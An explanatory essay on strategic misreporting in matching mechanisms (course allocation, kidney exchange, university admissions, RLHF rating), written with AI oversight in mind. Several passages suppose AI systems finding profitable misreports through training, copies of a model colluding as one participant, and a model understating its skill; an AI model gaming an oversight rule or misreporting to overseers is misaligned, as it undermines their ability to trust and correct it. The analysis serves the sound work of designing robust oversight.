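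| School | What the student knows | No envy constraint | Original envy constraint | Repaired constraint | Harvard draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (about 150 students) | Others' reports | 1 (0.04%) | 0 | 1 (0.04%) | 66 (8.0%) |
| Small | Distribution only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 (9.0%) |
| Ivy Small (about 500 students) | Others' reports | 21 (13.5%) | 15 (8.5%) | 1 (0.02%) | 107 (23.5%) |
| Ivy Small | Distribution only | 20 (7.4%) | 11 (4.7%) | 0 | 117 (20.7%) |
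| Biz (about 500 students) | Others' reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87 (26.3%) |
| Biz | Distribution only | 1 (0.7%) | 0 | 0 | 64 (21.6%) |

The last column is a check on the method, because researchers already knew that students could game the Harvard draft. The search found large gains from doing so at all three schools. The single misreports in the other columns may be false positives. A misreport that doesn't help the student has about a 5% chance of passing each test, so about one in 400 would pass both, and a search over 500 students could easily find one by luck.

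The 21 misreports at Ivy Small are far too many to be due to chance. Budish and colleagues write that about 7% of that school's students could gain without the envy constraint, but 21 out of about 500 is only about 4%. With the original constraint, the share is 3%. Few students could gain, but 8.5% is a sizable gain for those who could, and this version of the mechanism satisfied the formal criterion.

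Biz was about as large as Ivy Small but had almost no profitable misreports, so the number of students does not explain the difference between the schools. At Ivy Small, two courses were so popular that their prices exceeded some students' entire budgets. The researchers mention this as a possible clue but say they do not know the reason for the difference.

### A safeguard that rewarded a lie

To understand the gains at Ivy Small, the researchers simplified the students' preferences and studied individual cases. In one case, two students, given the invented names Alice and Bob, both want the last place in a popular computer science course. Alice wants independent study with her adviser even more, and would like to take both. Independent study has unlimited places, so its price is always zero. Bob's second choice is an economics course that is cheap but already full.

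If Bob doesn't get the computer science place, he will buy the economics course and make it overfull. To avoid this, the program adjusts the budgets so that Bob gets the computer science place and Alice gets only independent study, even if she has the better lottery number.

The envy constraint fails to protect Alice when she has the better number. Suppose she values independent study at 10 and computer science at 8. Her schedule is worth 10 to her, and Bob's would be worth 8. According to her truthful report, she does not envy him.

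Now suppose Alice rates independent study at 5. Her schedule appears to be worth less to her than Bob's, so whenever she has the better number, the constraint stops the program from giving Bob the place at her expense. Her chance of getting the computer science course rises, and she still gets independent study because nobody else can take it from her. If the lie won her the place every time she had the better number, which is half the time, her expected value would rise from 10 to 14.

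This lie never hurts Alice, so she only needs to know that independent study is always available. She doesn't need to know anyone else's report or her own lottery number. A rule like "give low ratings to anything you are sure to get" could spread among students as easily as the West Zone parents' advice spread in Boston.

The constraint did some good overall, since it reduced both the number of profitable misreports at Ivy Small and their average value. But it also made this one possible. The researchers had worked on the project for more than a year without predicting it. The search found it by changing ratings and keeping the changes that helped, which required no understanding of the mechanism. Training could find a profitable misreport for an AI system in roughly the same way.

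Their repair changes what counts as envy. They call a course contested if its price is above zero. Alice has contested envy of Bob if she would prefer some combination of his courses and the free courses to her own schedule. Bob's computer science place together with independent study is worth 18 to her, compared with the 10 she has. The new constraint therefore protects her when she tells the truth, and underrating independent study gains her nothing. In symbols, if student i has a better lottery number than student j, the constraint requires

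uᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(S) for every S ⊆ aⱼ ∪ F,

where aᵢ and aⱼ are their schedules, uᵢ is student i's reported value for a schedule, and F is the set of courses with a price of zero. The original constraint was the same without F. The repaired version is stricter, so it is also strategy-proof in the large, and with it the number of profitable misreports at Ivy Small fell from 15 to one.

After the repair, students could still sometimes gain by lying. In another case, Alice wants only the computer science course, while Bob prefers the cheap economics course but would like both. Alice falsely lists economics as her second choice. If she misses computer science, she will now overfill economics, so the program lowers Bob's budget until he can afford only economics, and Alice gets into computer science. This is riskier than the first lie, because Alice may end up in economics if it has room. The researchers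 suspect that a similar trick might work in the original mechanism, where budgets are purely random, because Alice's false demand would raise the price of economics and leave Bob with less to spend. They could not test this because the older program was too slow.

### How much the search can rule out

A search of this kind can prove that a profitable misreport exists but can't rule one out. This one changed ratings one at a time and stopped when no single change helped, so it would miss a lie that required two changes at once. With only five runs per change, it would also have missed some simple lies. But it could rerun the allocation with everyone's real reports, which no student could do. The table therefore gives a lower bound on how many students could gain by misreporting, but may overstate how many would find out how.

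The search also treated the submitted ratings as the students' true preferences, as Roth and Peranson did with residency lists. If some students had already misreported their preferences or made the kind of mistakes Budish and Kessler found, the search measured gains based on preferences slightly different from the students' real ones. *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, a 2022 paper on correcting such mistakes, treats them as a separate problem from the mechanism's incentives.

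Both the flaw and the main evidence that the repair works come from Ivy Small. The other two schools had almost nothing to repair, so tests there could show only that the new constraint did no harm. The researchers planned to test more schools as data became available. Their program can allocate courses at schools with several thousand students, but they searched for misreports only at the three smaller schools because each search requires many allocations.

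The problem may be worse in very small groups. Budish and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Wright and Vorobeychik, who adapted the mechanism to forming teams. In one test with 17 students, the adapted mechanism was significantly easier to game than a similarly adapted Harvard draft. A mechanism that is harder to game than another in a large population can evidently be easier to game in a small one, and some oversight protocols have fewer than 17 participants.

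Much of the evidence for the mechanism comes from people with a stake in it. In 2017, Wharton turned its system into a company, Cognomos, which sells course allocation software based on this research. Budish and Abraham Othman, another author of the 2023 paper, are founding directors, Budish holds shares, and the company supplied the data. They disclose these interests and published a flaw in their own design, which counts in their favour. But Bissias, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying Fair and Efficient Course Allocation Mechanisms*, complain that neither the software nor the data is public, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify the results or run their own search for misreports.

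## Kidney exchange: participants too large to ignore

In kidney exchange, a single hospital may act for dozens of patients, whereas each student in a course allocation asks for one timetable. The hospital can gain by leaving some of its patients out of its report.

People with kidney failure often have a relative or friend who is willing to donate a kidney but has an incompatible blood or tissue type. Kidney exchange lets two such patient-donor pairs swap, so that each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Three pairs can do the same in a ring. Surgeons usually perform all the operations in a swap or ring at the same time so that no donor can back out, which limits most rings to three pairs. A chain starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's own donor then gives to the next pair, and so on. The operations in a chain need not happen at the same time,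 and chains came to supply about 90% of transplants at the National Kidney Registry (NKR), the largest US exchange.

Blood types make some pairs much more useful than others. A type O donor can give to anyone, but a type O patient can receive only from a type O donor. Type A and type B donors can give to patients of their own type or type AB, and AB donors only to AB patients. A pair with a type A patient and a type O donor is therefore easy to match, while one with a type O patient and a type A donor is hard. Easy pairs are scarce because most O donors can give directly to their own patient and never need an exchange.

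### A hospital that hides two of its three pairs

Hospitals decide which pairs to register with an exchange, and they can arrange swaps among their own patients without telling anyone. Most exchanges use software to maximize the number of transplants, with extra weight for some patients, such as children. Suppose North Hospital has three pairs, three other hospitals have one each, and only blood type matters.

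| Pair | Hospital | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | AB | O |
| 2 | North | O | AB |
| 3 | North | B | A |
| 4 | Another hospital | O | A |
| 5 | Another hospital | A | AB |
| 6 | Another hospital | A | B |

If North registers all its pairs, the exchange can arrange five transplants. Pair 1's donor gives to pair 4, pair 4's donor gives to pair 5, and pair 5's donor gives to pair 1. Pairs 3 and 6 swap donors. Only pair 2 goes without a transplant, so North gets two.

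If North instead hides pairs 1 and 2, it can arrange the swap between them itself. Pairs 3 and 6 still swap through the exchange, so North now gets three transplants. But the total falls to four, because pairs 4 and 5 have lost the only O donor who could have helped them.

### What it costs to protect each hospital

Ashlagi and Roth (2014), in *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange*, studied this problem after hospitals had begun to keep their easy-to-match pairs for themselves. They first considered an exchange that guarantees each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone. With rings of up to three pairs, this guarantee can halve the total number of transplants in the worst case.

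In a large pool, keeping the promise usually reduces the number of transplants very little. Ashlagi and Roth prove that if the number of hospitals grows while each stays below a certain size, the loss is almost always only about 1%. The loss comes from pairs like North's pair 1, with an AB patient and an O donor. Such a pair makes three transplants possible in a ring with pairs like 4 and 5, but only two in a swap with a pair like 2. These pairs are about 1% of the pool, so using them less efficiently has little effect on the total.

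Their simulations suggest that keeping the promise also loses few transplants in pools of realistic size. With 16 hospitals averaging ten pairs each, an exchange that knew about every pair could arrange 88.8 transplants on average, or 88.1 if it kept the promise. If every hospital first matched as many of its own pairs as it could, the total fell 13%, to 76.9.

The promise alone is not enough to get hospitals to register all their pairs. North could arrange only two transplants alone and gets two by registering every pair, so the exchange has kept its promise, but North still gains by hiding pairs.

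Adding hospitals also does not remove the incentive to hide pairs when the exchange simply maximises transplants. A hospital with one easy and one hard pair that can swap with each other is sure of two transplants if it hides both. If it registers them in a large pool, the easy pair will almost certainly find a match, but the hard pair competes with many others and has less than an even chance. Hiding them therefore gains the hospital more than half a transplant on average, however many other hospitals take part, so the rule is manipulable in the large.

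Ashlagi and Roth designed a bonus mechanism to correct this. It gives a place to each hard pair that a hospital could have matched itself, then assigns the remaining places by lottery. A hospital gets one lottery ticket for every hard pair it registered, including those that already have a place. Each winning ticket gives a place to another of the hospital's hard pairs.

Suppose a hospital has one easy pair that could swap with either of its two hard pairs, and the other hospitals have two easy and four hard pairs between them. If the hospital registers all three of its pairs, one of its hard pairs gets a place immediately, and its two tickets give its other hard pair a 60% chance of one. It can then expect 2.6 transplants, including the one for the easy pair's patient. If it holds back the easy pair to match with one of its own hard pairs that misses out, it can expect only 2.53.

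With this mechanism, truthful reporting is an ε-equilibrium, and ε goes to zero as the number of hospitals grows. The mechanism reduces the number of transplants by only about 1%. By contrast, Ashlagi and Roth prove that no exactly strategy-proof mechanism that keeps the promise can guarantee more than half the maximum number of transplants, or more than seven-eighths if it uses chance. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of approximate truthfulness, because the 1% is for a typical large pool and the other figures are for the worst possible one.

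A hospital can benefit from hiding pairs without working out the best set to hide. According to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), finding that set is computationally very hard when rings of three are allowed. But any hospital could easily think of matching whatever pairs it can internally and registering the rest, and this strategy benefited hospitals in Ashlagi and Roth's simulations.

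### How many transplants the United States lost

*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) combined records of all US kidney exchange transplants from 2008 to 2014 with data from the three largest exchanges. It found that 62% of the transplants took place outside those exchanges, between a donor and recipient at the same hospital.

Hospitals often used scarce O donors wastefully. In the exchanges they arranged internally, 22.8% of O donors gave to patients who were not type O, compared with 6.5% at the NKR. Giving an O kidney to such a patient can make sense if the patient's immune system would reject a kidney from almost any other donor. That was true of about half of these cases at the NKR, but almost none within hospitals.

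To estimate the total loss, Agarwal and colleagues simulated the NKR's daily operations with different numbers of patients and donors. At its actual size, the NKR arranged 0.51 transplants per donor. They estimate that a typical hospital running its own exchange had nine donors a year and arranged 0.16 transplants per donor. Even the largest such programme, at Methodist Hospital in San Antonio, arranged 0.42. If every hospital had matched the NKR's rate, there would have been about 500 more transplants a year, on top of the 800 or so that took place. A more conservative calculation puts the increase at 240.

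Part of this loss came from how the exchanges rewarded hospitals. A hospital's reward for registering a pair was, in effect, the chance that the pair's patient would get a kidney. That chance was about 0.80 for an easy pair, whose registration made 1.34 additional transplants possible, and about 0.36 for a hard pair, whose registration added only about 0.05. A hospital with two easy pairs that could swap kidneys was sure of two transplants if it matched them itself, but could expect only 1.6 if it registered them with the NKR.

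Agarwal and colleagues estimate that these poorly set rewards prevent between 55 and 120 transplants a year. They had no reliable data on how strongly hospitals respond to rewards, so they assumed that a 1% increase in the reward would bring in between 2% and 6% more pairs. Even 120 transplants is only half of their most conservative estimate of the total loss.

They attribute much of the rest to the cost of taking part. The NKR charged hospitals about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for tests and staff time. These costs are small compared with the roughly $1.1 million a transplant is worth to society, but a hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 in revenue, most of which covers expenses.

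The pattern of participation supports both explanations. About 80% of hospitals performing 250 kidney transplants a year used the NKR, compared with 30% of those performing 50. Fixed costs can explain why small hospitals stayed away, but a wish to help their own patients can't, because small hospitals have the fewest chances to match patients internally. Among hospitals that did use the NKR, the larger ones arranged a greater share of their exchanges elsewhere, as they would if they were keeping easy pairs for themselves. The five largest hospitals faced the same rules, but their use of the NKR ranged from none to more than 75% of their exchanges.

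*Low-Risk Mechanisms for the Kidney Exchange Game* (2015) argues that a hospital will probably stay truthful if it loses very little by doing so. The evidence on fees makes this less reassuring, because hospitals reacted to costs that look trivial beside the value of a transplant. A designer has to judge whether ε is small relative to what the participant stands to gain, which may be far less than the outcome is worth to everyone else.

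### Priorities, points and mandates

The simplest remedy is for an exchange to favour the matches a hospital could have made on its own. The US government's pilot programme gave 75 extra points to matches within one hospital, and Sandholm, Gentry and colleagues (2013) reran 15 of its past match runs with other values, from zero to almost ten million. *Revising Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program Priority Points*, by Woodbury and Stewart, describes a survey in which 57% of respondents thought hospitals still had too little incentive to register pairs they could match internally. In 2015, the programme's kidney committee proposed raising the points. Ashlagi and Roth object that extra points do not guarantee a hospital its own matches and may also lead the exchange to use easy-to-match pairs inefficiently.

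Another approach is to reward hospitals for what they contribute. When a hospital registered an altruistic donor, most exchanges already gave a kidney to one of its unpaired patients. Some time after 2014, the NKR also began to reward hospitals for registering easy-to-match patients and donors. Its report for the end of 2020 (National Kidney Registry, 2021) ranked hospitals as "Center Liquidity Contributors" and counted the match offers that resulted.

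The NKR has grown since then. It arranged about a third of the country's roughly 800 exchange transplants in 2014 and later reported more than 1,000 transplants a year. The National Kidney Registry (2024) also reported that the median wait for type O patients had fallen from 3.4 to 2.5 months, but it credited the drop to compatible pairs, who could have gone ahead without an exchange but joined to find a better match. These figures come from the NKR itself and don't separate the effect of its rewards from that of other changes, so they can't show whether hospitals now hide fewer pairs.

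Agarwal and colleagues propose a points system based on how many transplants each pair makes possible. A hospital would lose one point whenever one of its patients got a kidney and earn points for the pairs it registered. By their formula, an easy pair would earn about 1.7 points and a hard pair about 0.14. The hospital would receive the points only after a transplant, since otherwise it could earn them by registering sham pairs. They also recommend subsidies, because they warn that an exchange does not produce enough transplants for points alone to compensate hospitals for all their costs.

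A points system can be exactly strategy-proof under strong assumptions. *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs* (2019) describes one that also achieves the maximum number of transplants if every pair stays in the pool for only one period and the exchange knows how many pairs each hospital receives on average. Agarwal and colleagues criticise this system for giving the same credit for easy-to-match and hard-to-match pairs.

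Governments can also require hospitals to take part, as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands do. But a hospital could evade such a rule by registering its pairs and setting their maximum travel distance to zero, so that they could only be matched internally. A mandate could also discourage exchange. Suppose a hospital values a transplant at $50,000 and can match 30% of its pairs itself, while a national exchange can match 50%. Without a mandate, the hospital registers its pairs if registration costs less than $10,000 per pair. If the government bans internal exchanges, the hospital registers its pairs at any cost up to $25,000 each, but above that it stops arranging exchanges at all.

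Chains give hospitals another chance to misreport, even after they have registered everyone. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (2021) points out that a hospital could pretend a donor had backed out partway through a chain, then use that donor's kidney for its own patients. A mechanism that rewards only complete registration would not prevent this.

### Counting decision-makers instead of reports

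The number of pairs in a pool is a poor measure of how much one hospital can distort the result. Suppose a pool has 100 easy pairs and 200 hard ones, and each easy pair can swap with any one hard pair. If all the hospitals register all their pairs, each hard pair has a 50% chance of a match.

A hospital with one easy pair and two hard ones can match one hard pair itself and register only the other. This reduces the chance of a match for other hospitals' hard pairs from 50% to 49.7%. But a hospital that controls half of the pool can match 50 hard pairs itself and register the other 50. This leaves only 50 easy pairs for 150 hard ones, so the chance falls to 33%. Making the pool ten times larger would not help if the hospital still controlled half of it.

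Ashlagi and Roth's guarantee depends on this distinction. Their proof assumes that any one hospital's report barely changes the odds in the lottery, which is true only if each hospital has a tiny share of the pool. When they wrote, a fifth of the hospitals in the large US exchanges supplied more than half of the pairs. Some exchanges have far fewer participants. Australia and New Zealand announced a joint programme in 2019. If each country decides as a unit which pairs to share, the programme has only two participants, however many patients they register.

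Each participant in a large-population guarantee should therefore be an independent decision-maker, and even the largest must control only a small share of the reports. An overseer who collects 10,000 ratings from copies of three AI models has at most three independent participants, as in the earlier example of copies that vote together. A company that enters many versions of its model on a public leaderboard is also one participant, and it can choose which versions to reveal, as a hospital can with its patient-donor pairs.

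## Exactly truthful matches in which people still misreported

The hospitals that hid patients from a kidney exchange gained transplants by doing so. By contrast, applicants in several university admissions systems have misreported their preferences even though they had nothing to gain under rules designed to make truthful reporting optimal. In some of these systems, the organisers had repeatedly told applicants that lying could only hurt them. Economists can detect some of these misreports because applicants rank the same degree both with and without funding.

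### Turning down a scholarship in Israel

Since 2014, most graduate psychology programmes in Israel have admitted students through a version of applicant-proposing deferred acceptance. Some programmes offer a few places with a scholarship, worth about $2,000 to $23,000 a year for a master's student. Applicants rank the funded and unfunded places separately, because someone may prefer programme A with a scholarship, then programme B, then programme A without one.

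Almost no applicant could have a reason to rank an unfunded place above a funded place in the same programme, because the scholarship is prestigious and has no conditions attached, and neither the programmes nor other applicants see the lists. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, therefore counted a list as a misreport if it ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. In 2014 and 2015, applicants submitted 704 lists that could have revealed such a misreport, and 137 of them (19.5%) did. Of these, 68 left out a funded place, 73 ranked one below the unfunded place in the same programme, and four did both.

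In every email and letter, the matching system and the departments advised applicants to be truthful, and the website explained why. Lists could be any length, and a pop-up alert appeared if someone ranked only one version of a programme.

A dislike of scholarships does not explain the pattern well. Of the 289 lists that included several programmes with both kinds of place, 24 ranked the funded place higher for one programme but not for another. When Hassidim and colleagues asked applicants for their reasons, most said that their chances were slim or that they wanted to improve their chances of admission. In a survey after the first match, 18% of respondents thought that ranking programmes likely to admit them gave them a strategic advantage, although the question included a reminder that it did not.

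Applicants whom no programme wanted were more than twice as likely as others to misreport in this way, so the total harm was small. If all 130 people who misreported had ranked the funded place just above the unfunded one, three of them would have won a scholarship, or ten if they had all ranked it first.

Applicants probably also misreported in ways that their lists could not reveal. In a 2015 telephone survey, 59 of 292 applicants said they had moved a programme above or below its true position, and only 18 of those 59 had submitted a list with a detectable misreport. The survey also missed many misreports, since only 29 of the 53 respondents whose lists contained a detectable misreport admitted to it.

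### Hungary, Australia and the American residency match

The Israeli match was new and fairly small, so its applicants might have been unusually confused. Hungary's system is much larger, with about 100,000 applicants a year, and has used a version of deferred acceptance since 2008. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2017), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, looked for applicants who passed up a tuition waiver worth between $2,000 and $23,000 over three years. In the Australian state of Victoria, many courses have two versions that are identical except for the fee. In 2007, the full-fee version was about 17,000 Australian dollars a year and the reduced-fee version about 7,000. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic ‘Mistakes’*, looked for applicants who listed only the full-fee version.

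Neither system is exactly strategy-proof, because Hungary charged for long lists and later capped them, and Victoria allows only 12 courses, so some applicants have to choose which options to leave out. But Hungarian applicants paid nothing extra to add the funded version of a programme they had already listed, and the Australian study considered only people who had listed fewer than 12 courses. Leaving out the cheaper version therefore could not have helped any of these applicants.

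*Stable Matching with Mistaken Agents* (Artemov, Che and He, 2023) compares the three countries in a table. The last column gives a range because nobody knows how high each applicant would have ranked the option they left out or ranked too low.

| Match | Applicants whose lists could reveal a misreport | Misreported | Would have had a different result if truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, university | 92,777 | 15,653 (17%) | 669 to 1,479 |
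| Victoria, university | 2,915 | 1,009 (35%) | 14 to 201 |
| Israel, psychology | 672 | 130 (19%) | 3 to 10 |

The rates depend heavily on which applicants are in the denominator. The 1,009 Australians are 35% of those who listed a full-fee course with a cheaper version, but only 3.6% of the 27,922 applicants who listed fewer than 12 courses. The cost in Hungary may also be higher than the table suggests. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023) found in the published version of their study, *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, that 11% of applicants passed up a free chance of a waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of those choices made a difference, and they cost $6,600 on average.

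In the American residency match, applicants have no pairs of places with an obvious order, so Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, asked them directly whether their lists reflected their true preferences. He surveyed 579 students at 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their lists but before they knew their results. About 17% said their list did not reflect their true preferences, including 5% who said they had chosen it strategically. Only two people thought they had made a mistake. Most of the others mentioned a partner, family or location, and may not have counted these as "preferences", so 5% is the safer estimate of misreporting.

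Hardly any applicants in the residency match can gain by misreporting, so nearly all the students who tried to be strategic must have been wrong to think it could help. Most had also heard the correct advice, because the match's website explains that truthful ranking is best and medical schools advise students on the process.

### Why most of the misreports changed nothing

Under a strategy-proof rule, no report does better than the truthful one, but others may do equally well. An applicant whose exam score is far too low for a funded place gets the same result whether or not she lists it, so she has no incentive either to lie about that place or to be truthful.

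Evidence from Victoria suggests that many applicants understood this. They could revise their lists after learning their exam scores. Over time, more of them left out the reduced-fee version of a course, but fewer did so when the omission would have changed their result. Applicants with low scores left it out more often, even compared with others of similar academic ability.

A reform in Hungary provides stronger evidence that slim chances cause misreports. In 2012, the government cut the number of funded places in business and economics from 4,900 to 250 and made deep cuts in law and social sciences. Other fields lost few places. Shorrer and Sóvágó compared the two groups of fields before and after the reform and estimated that the cuts raised the rate of obvious mistakes among school leavers by 19 percentage points, from a baseline of 6%. A later paper, *Dominated choices under deferred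 acceptance mechanism*, also found that applicants in Hungary made more dominated choices when funded places became harder to get.

But people sometimes wrongly judge a misreport to be harmless. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory experiment by the economist Shengwu Li, in which groups of four people ranked four cash prizes and a computer used the rankings to assign the prizes in order of random priority scores. The best strategy was to rank the prizes by value, but 29% of the lists were in a different order. People with the lowest priority score were about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport than people with the highest. Misreports cost people about 21 cents on average, a third of what they typically earned in a round. The instructions did not state that truthful ranking was best.

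Artemov and colleagues (2023) show that a match can produce nearly the same result as truthful lists would, even when almost all applicants misreport. They assume that universities rank applicants by scores the applicants already know, and that every applicant comes within ε of their best possible payoff once the market is large enough. Admission cut-offs become predictable in such a market, so applicants can safely leave out universities they can't get into, but they have to list the best one they can.

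The lists are much less reliable as data. In a simulation, Artemov and colleagues changed the admission rules and tried to predict where each applicant would go. They got 40% of the placements wrong when they assumed that applicants would submit the same lists as before. The error fell to 4.5% when they assumed only that each applicant had got their favourite university within reach, and estimated preferences from that. The old lists gave poor predictions because applicants had left out universities that the new rules brought within reach. An overseer who collects reports from AI systems under one set of rewards and uses them to predict behaviour under another could make the same error.

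### Making the truth easy to see

One explanation for why people misreport when it hurts their own interests is that they can't see why truth is best. Suppose a painting is worth $50 to a bidder in a sealed-bid second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding $50 is a best strategy whatever the others do. But depending on the other bids, she may lose with a bid of $50 or win the painting for $5 with a bid of $40. To see that $50 is still the better bid, she has to compare her two bids against the same set of other bids, and do this for every possible set.

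Now suppose the auctioneer raises the price gradually and bidders drop out until only one is left. If she leaves when the price reaches $40, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at $50, at worst she also gets nothing, so she doesn't have to think about the other bidders. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) recounts that people are more likely to follow the truthful strategy in this ascending auction, although in theory both auctions give the same result.

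Li introduced obvious strategy-proofness in 2017 to explain the difference. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a participant might depart from it, the worst result of continuing is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if telling the truth is obviously dominant for everyone. The ascending auction and letting people choose prizes one after another both meet this standard, but the sealed-bid auction and collecting people's lists in advance do not.

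Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved that deferred acceptance cannot, in general, be made obviously strategy-proof for applicants. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) offers a less demanding way to recognise that truthful reporting is best, in which a participant compares only neighbouring reports. Suppose a painting is worth $50 to a bidder in a second-price auction. Bids are in whole dollars, and the painting goes unsold if the top bids tie. Raising her bid from $30 to $31 matters only if the highest rival bid is exactly $30, and she then gets a $50 painting for $30. Raising it from $60 to $61 matters only if the highest rival bid is $60, and she then loses $10. She can reach $50 in one-dollar steps without comparing distant bids. The same approach works for deferred acceptance.

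This resembles the search that found profitable lies in course allocation. In a mechanism with this property, such a search would tend to move towards truthful reports. But changes that never affect the result, such as swapping two universities that would both reject the applicant, would not guide the search, so harmless misreports could remain.

A designer can also tell people what to do. In a laboratory experiment, Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Transparency and Fairness in School Choice Mechanisms*, explained the rules of deferred acceptance to one group, told a second group only that strategic behaviour would never benefit them, and gave a third group both the rules and the advice. The advice strongly increased truthful reporting, and adding the rules made no significant difference. About 30% of matchings were stable with the rules alone, 100% with the advice alone, and 87.5% with both. Under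 the Boston mechanism, where the best strategy was a particular misreport, telling people that strategy did not make them more likely to use it.

Hermstrüwer also cites an experiment by Guillen and Hakimov on top trading cycles, in which telling people that truthful reporting was best made them more truthful, while describing the procedure made them less so. But Guillen and Hing found that wrong advice reduced truthful reporting under the same mechanism.

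Advice seems to work less well outside the laboratory. The Israeli applicants had received such advice many times. Shorrer and Sóvágó quote a report on school choice in Denver and New Orleans. Many parents there had heard that they should rank schools in their true order, but few trusted the message, and they commonly acted on their own inaccurate theories of how the match worked. People in a laboratory have less reason to suspect the experimenter and no friends or consultants offering other advice.

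### Language models in the same mechanisms

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested whether language models follow a truthful strategy more reliably than people do. The models acted for job seekers, pupils and parents. Each market had five applicants and five employers, schools or nurseries with one place each. Every model was given everyone's preferences, which makes a profitable lie easier to find. The researchers ran each combination of mechanism, setting and preferences 100 times.

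They compared deferred acceptance with four other mechanisms, including a variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. In ordinary deferred acceptance, an applicant may hold a place long enough to displace someone else and then lose it anyway. The variant cancels such applications and runs the match again. This gives applicants better places overall, but they can sometimes gain by lying. People still seem to be more truthful under the variant. In an earlier experiment by Cerrone and colleagues, 65% to 70% of human participants were truthful under it, compared with 45% to 55% under ordinary deferred acceptance.

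Hoshino and colleagues predicted that the models would respond to incentives more rationally than people, and so be more truthful than people under ordinary deferred acceptance and less truthful under the variant. But the models were substantially more truthful than people under both. Top trading cycles did not always produce more truthful reports than the variant, even though it is strategy-proof and the variant is not.

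The models' truthfulness therefore did not depend mainly on whether they could gain by lying. They were probably truthful because the prompt gave each model a list of preferences, and copying it was the easiest way to follow instructions. The experiment did not isolate the effect of telling a model that it is safe to report truthfully. It also provides little evidence about models trained with rewards for the results of their reports, since those models have had many chances to learn which reports are rewarded.

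### Is exactness worth its cost?

These results could be evidence that exact truthfulness has little value. People misreported when they could gain nothing by it, and in one experiment they were more truthful under a rule that sometimes rewarded lying. If human raters behave similarly, clear and trustworthy instructions may improve an oversight protocol more than removing the last small gain from misreporting. Exact truthfulness also often reduces efficiency, as it would have at Harvard, and a designer who allowed that small gain could avoid some of the loss.

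But this argument covers only small gains. Boston's families had much more to gain from lying, and many of them learned to do it. The Australian and Hungarian applicants also responded to incentives, since they misreported more when it was less likely to hurt them. Their mistakes therefore don't show that incentives don't matter.

Exactness also helps an overseer interpret the misreports that remain. A Boston family that ranked a popular school below its true position may have been following a good strategy, and the only way to stop it was to change the rule. An Israeli applicant who did the same with a scholarship had made a mistake, which the organisers could address by explaining the rule better or even correcting the list automatically. An overseer who catches an AI system misreporting under an exact rule can likewise exclude the possibility that it found a way to gain, whereas under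 an approximately truthful rule it may have found one of the remaining gains.

This advantage is probably the better reason to want exactness in AI oversight, but it depends on knowing what participants care about. Shorrer and Sóvágó acknowledge that they can call the Hungarian choices mistakes only if applicants care only about their own placement. That assumption is reasonable for a student and a tuition waiver, but much less safe for an AI system whose preferences its developer does not know. A model that understates its skill may have misunderstood the test, or it may value something the designer left out of the reward, and a rule that is exact for the intended reward cannot distinguish these cases.

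## People who rate AI models and have a stake in the result

The Israeli applicants who passed up scholarships gained nothing by it. People who compare the answers of AI models may have more to gain, because their choices help decide how a model behaves or whose model ranks first. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer, and then trains the chatbot to score well on it. A public leaderboard collects the same kind of choice but uses it to rank whole models. Both usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a score R and assumes that A beats B with probability

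e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

A rater who only picks between two answers can still exaggerate how much she prefers one kind. If two kinds of answer differ in value to her by 0.5, she will honestly pick the better kind about 62% of the time. If she picks it 88% of the time instead, the difference appears to be 2, four times its true size.

What counts as an honest rating depends on the job. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, the researchers wanted to capture their own preferences and wrote the raters' instructions accordingly. They tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An honest rater in that job gives her best guess at what the researchers want, so she would be misreporting if she voted for her own taste. Other developers want to know what the raters themselves prefer.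 Lies are hard to spot in either case, because honest raters often disagree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the raters OpenAI selected agreed with one another 76% of the time, and Anthropic's only 63%.

### One rater who overstates her preferences

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who lie to steer the finished model. The developer gives each of k raters n pairs of answers to compare. Each rater values an answer by her own weighted sum of d features, such as length or politeness. A strategic rater makes all her comparisons as if she had different weights. Her payoff is the value of the trained model's behaviour according to her true weights, and the developer wants the highest average payoff across raters.

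Suppose a model can give one of two answers. Answer A scores 0.5 for humour and 0.5 for caution, while answer B scores 0.75 for humour and 0 for caution. Rater 1 cares only about humour, and rater 2 only about caution. If both are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give A. Now rater 1 pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes humour. A then appears to be worth nothing to her, so its total falls to 0.5 and the model gives B. Rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5.

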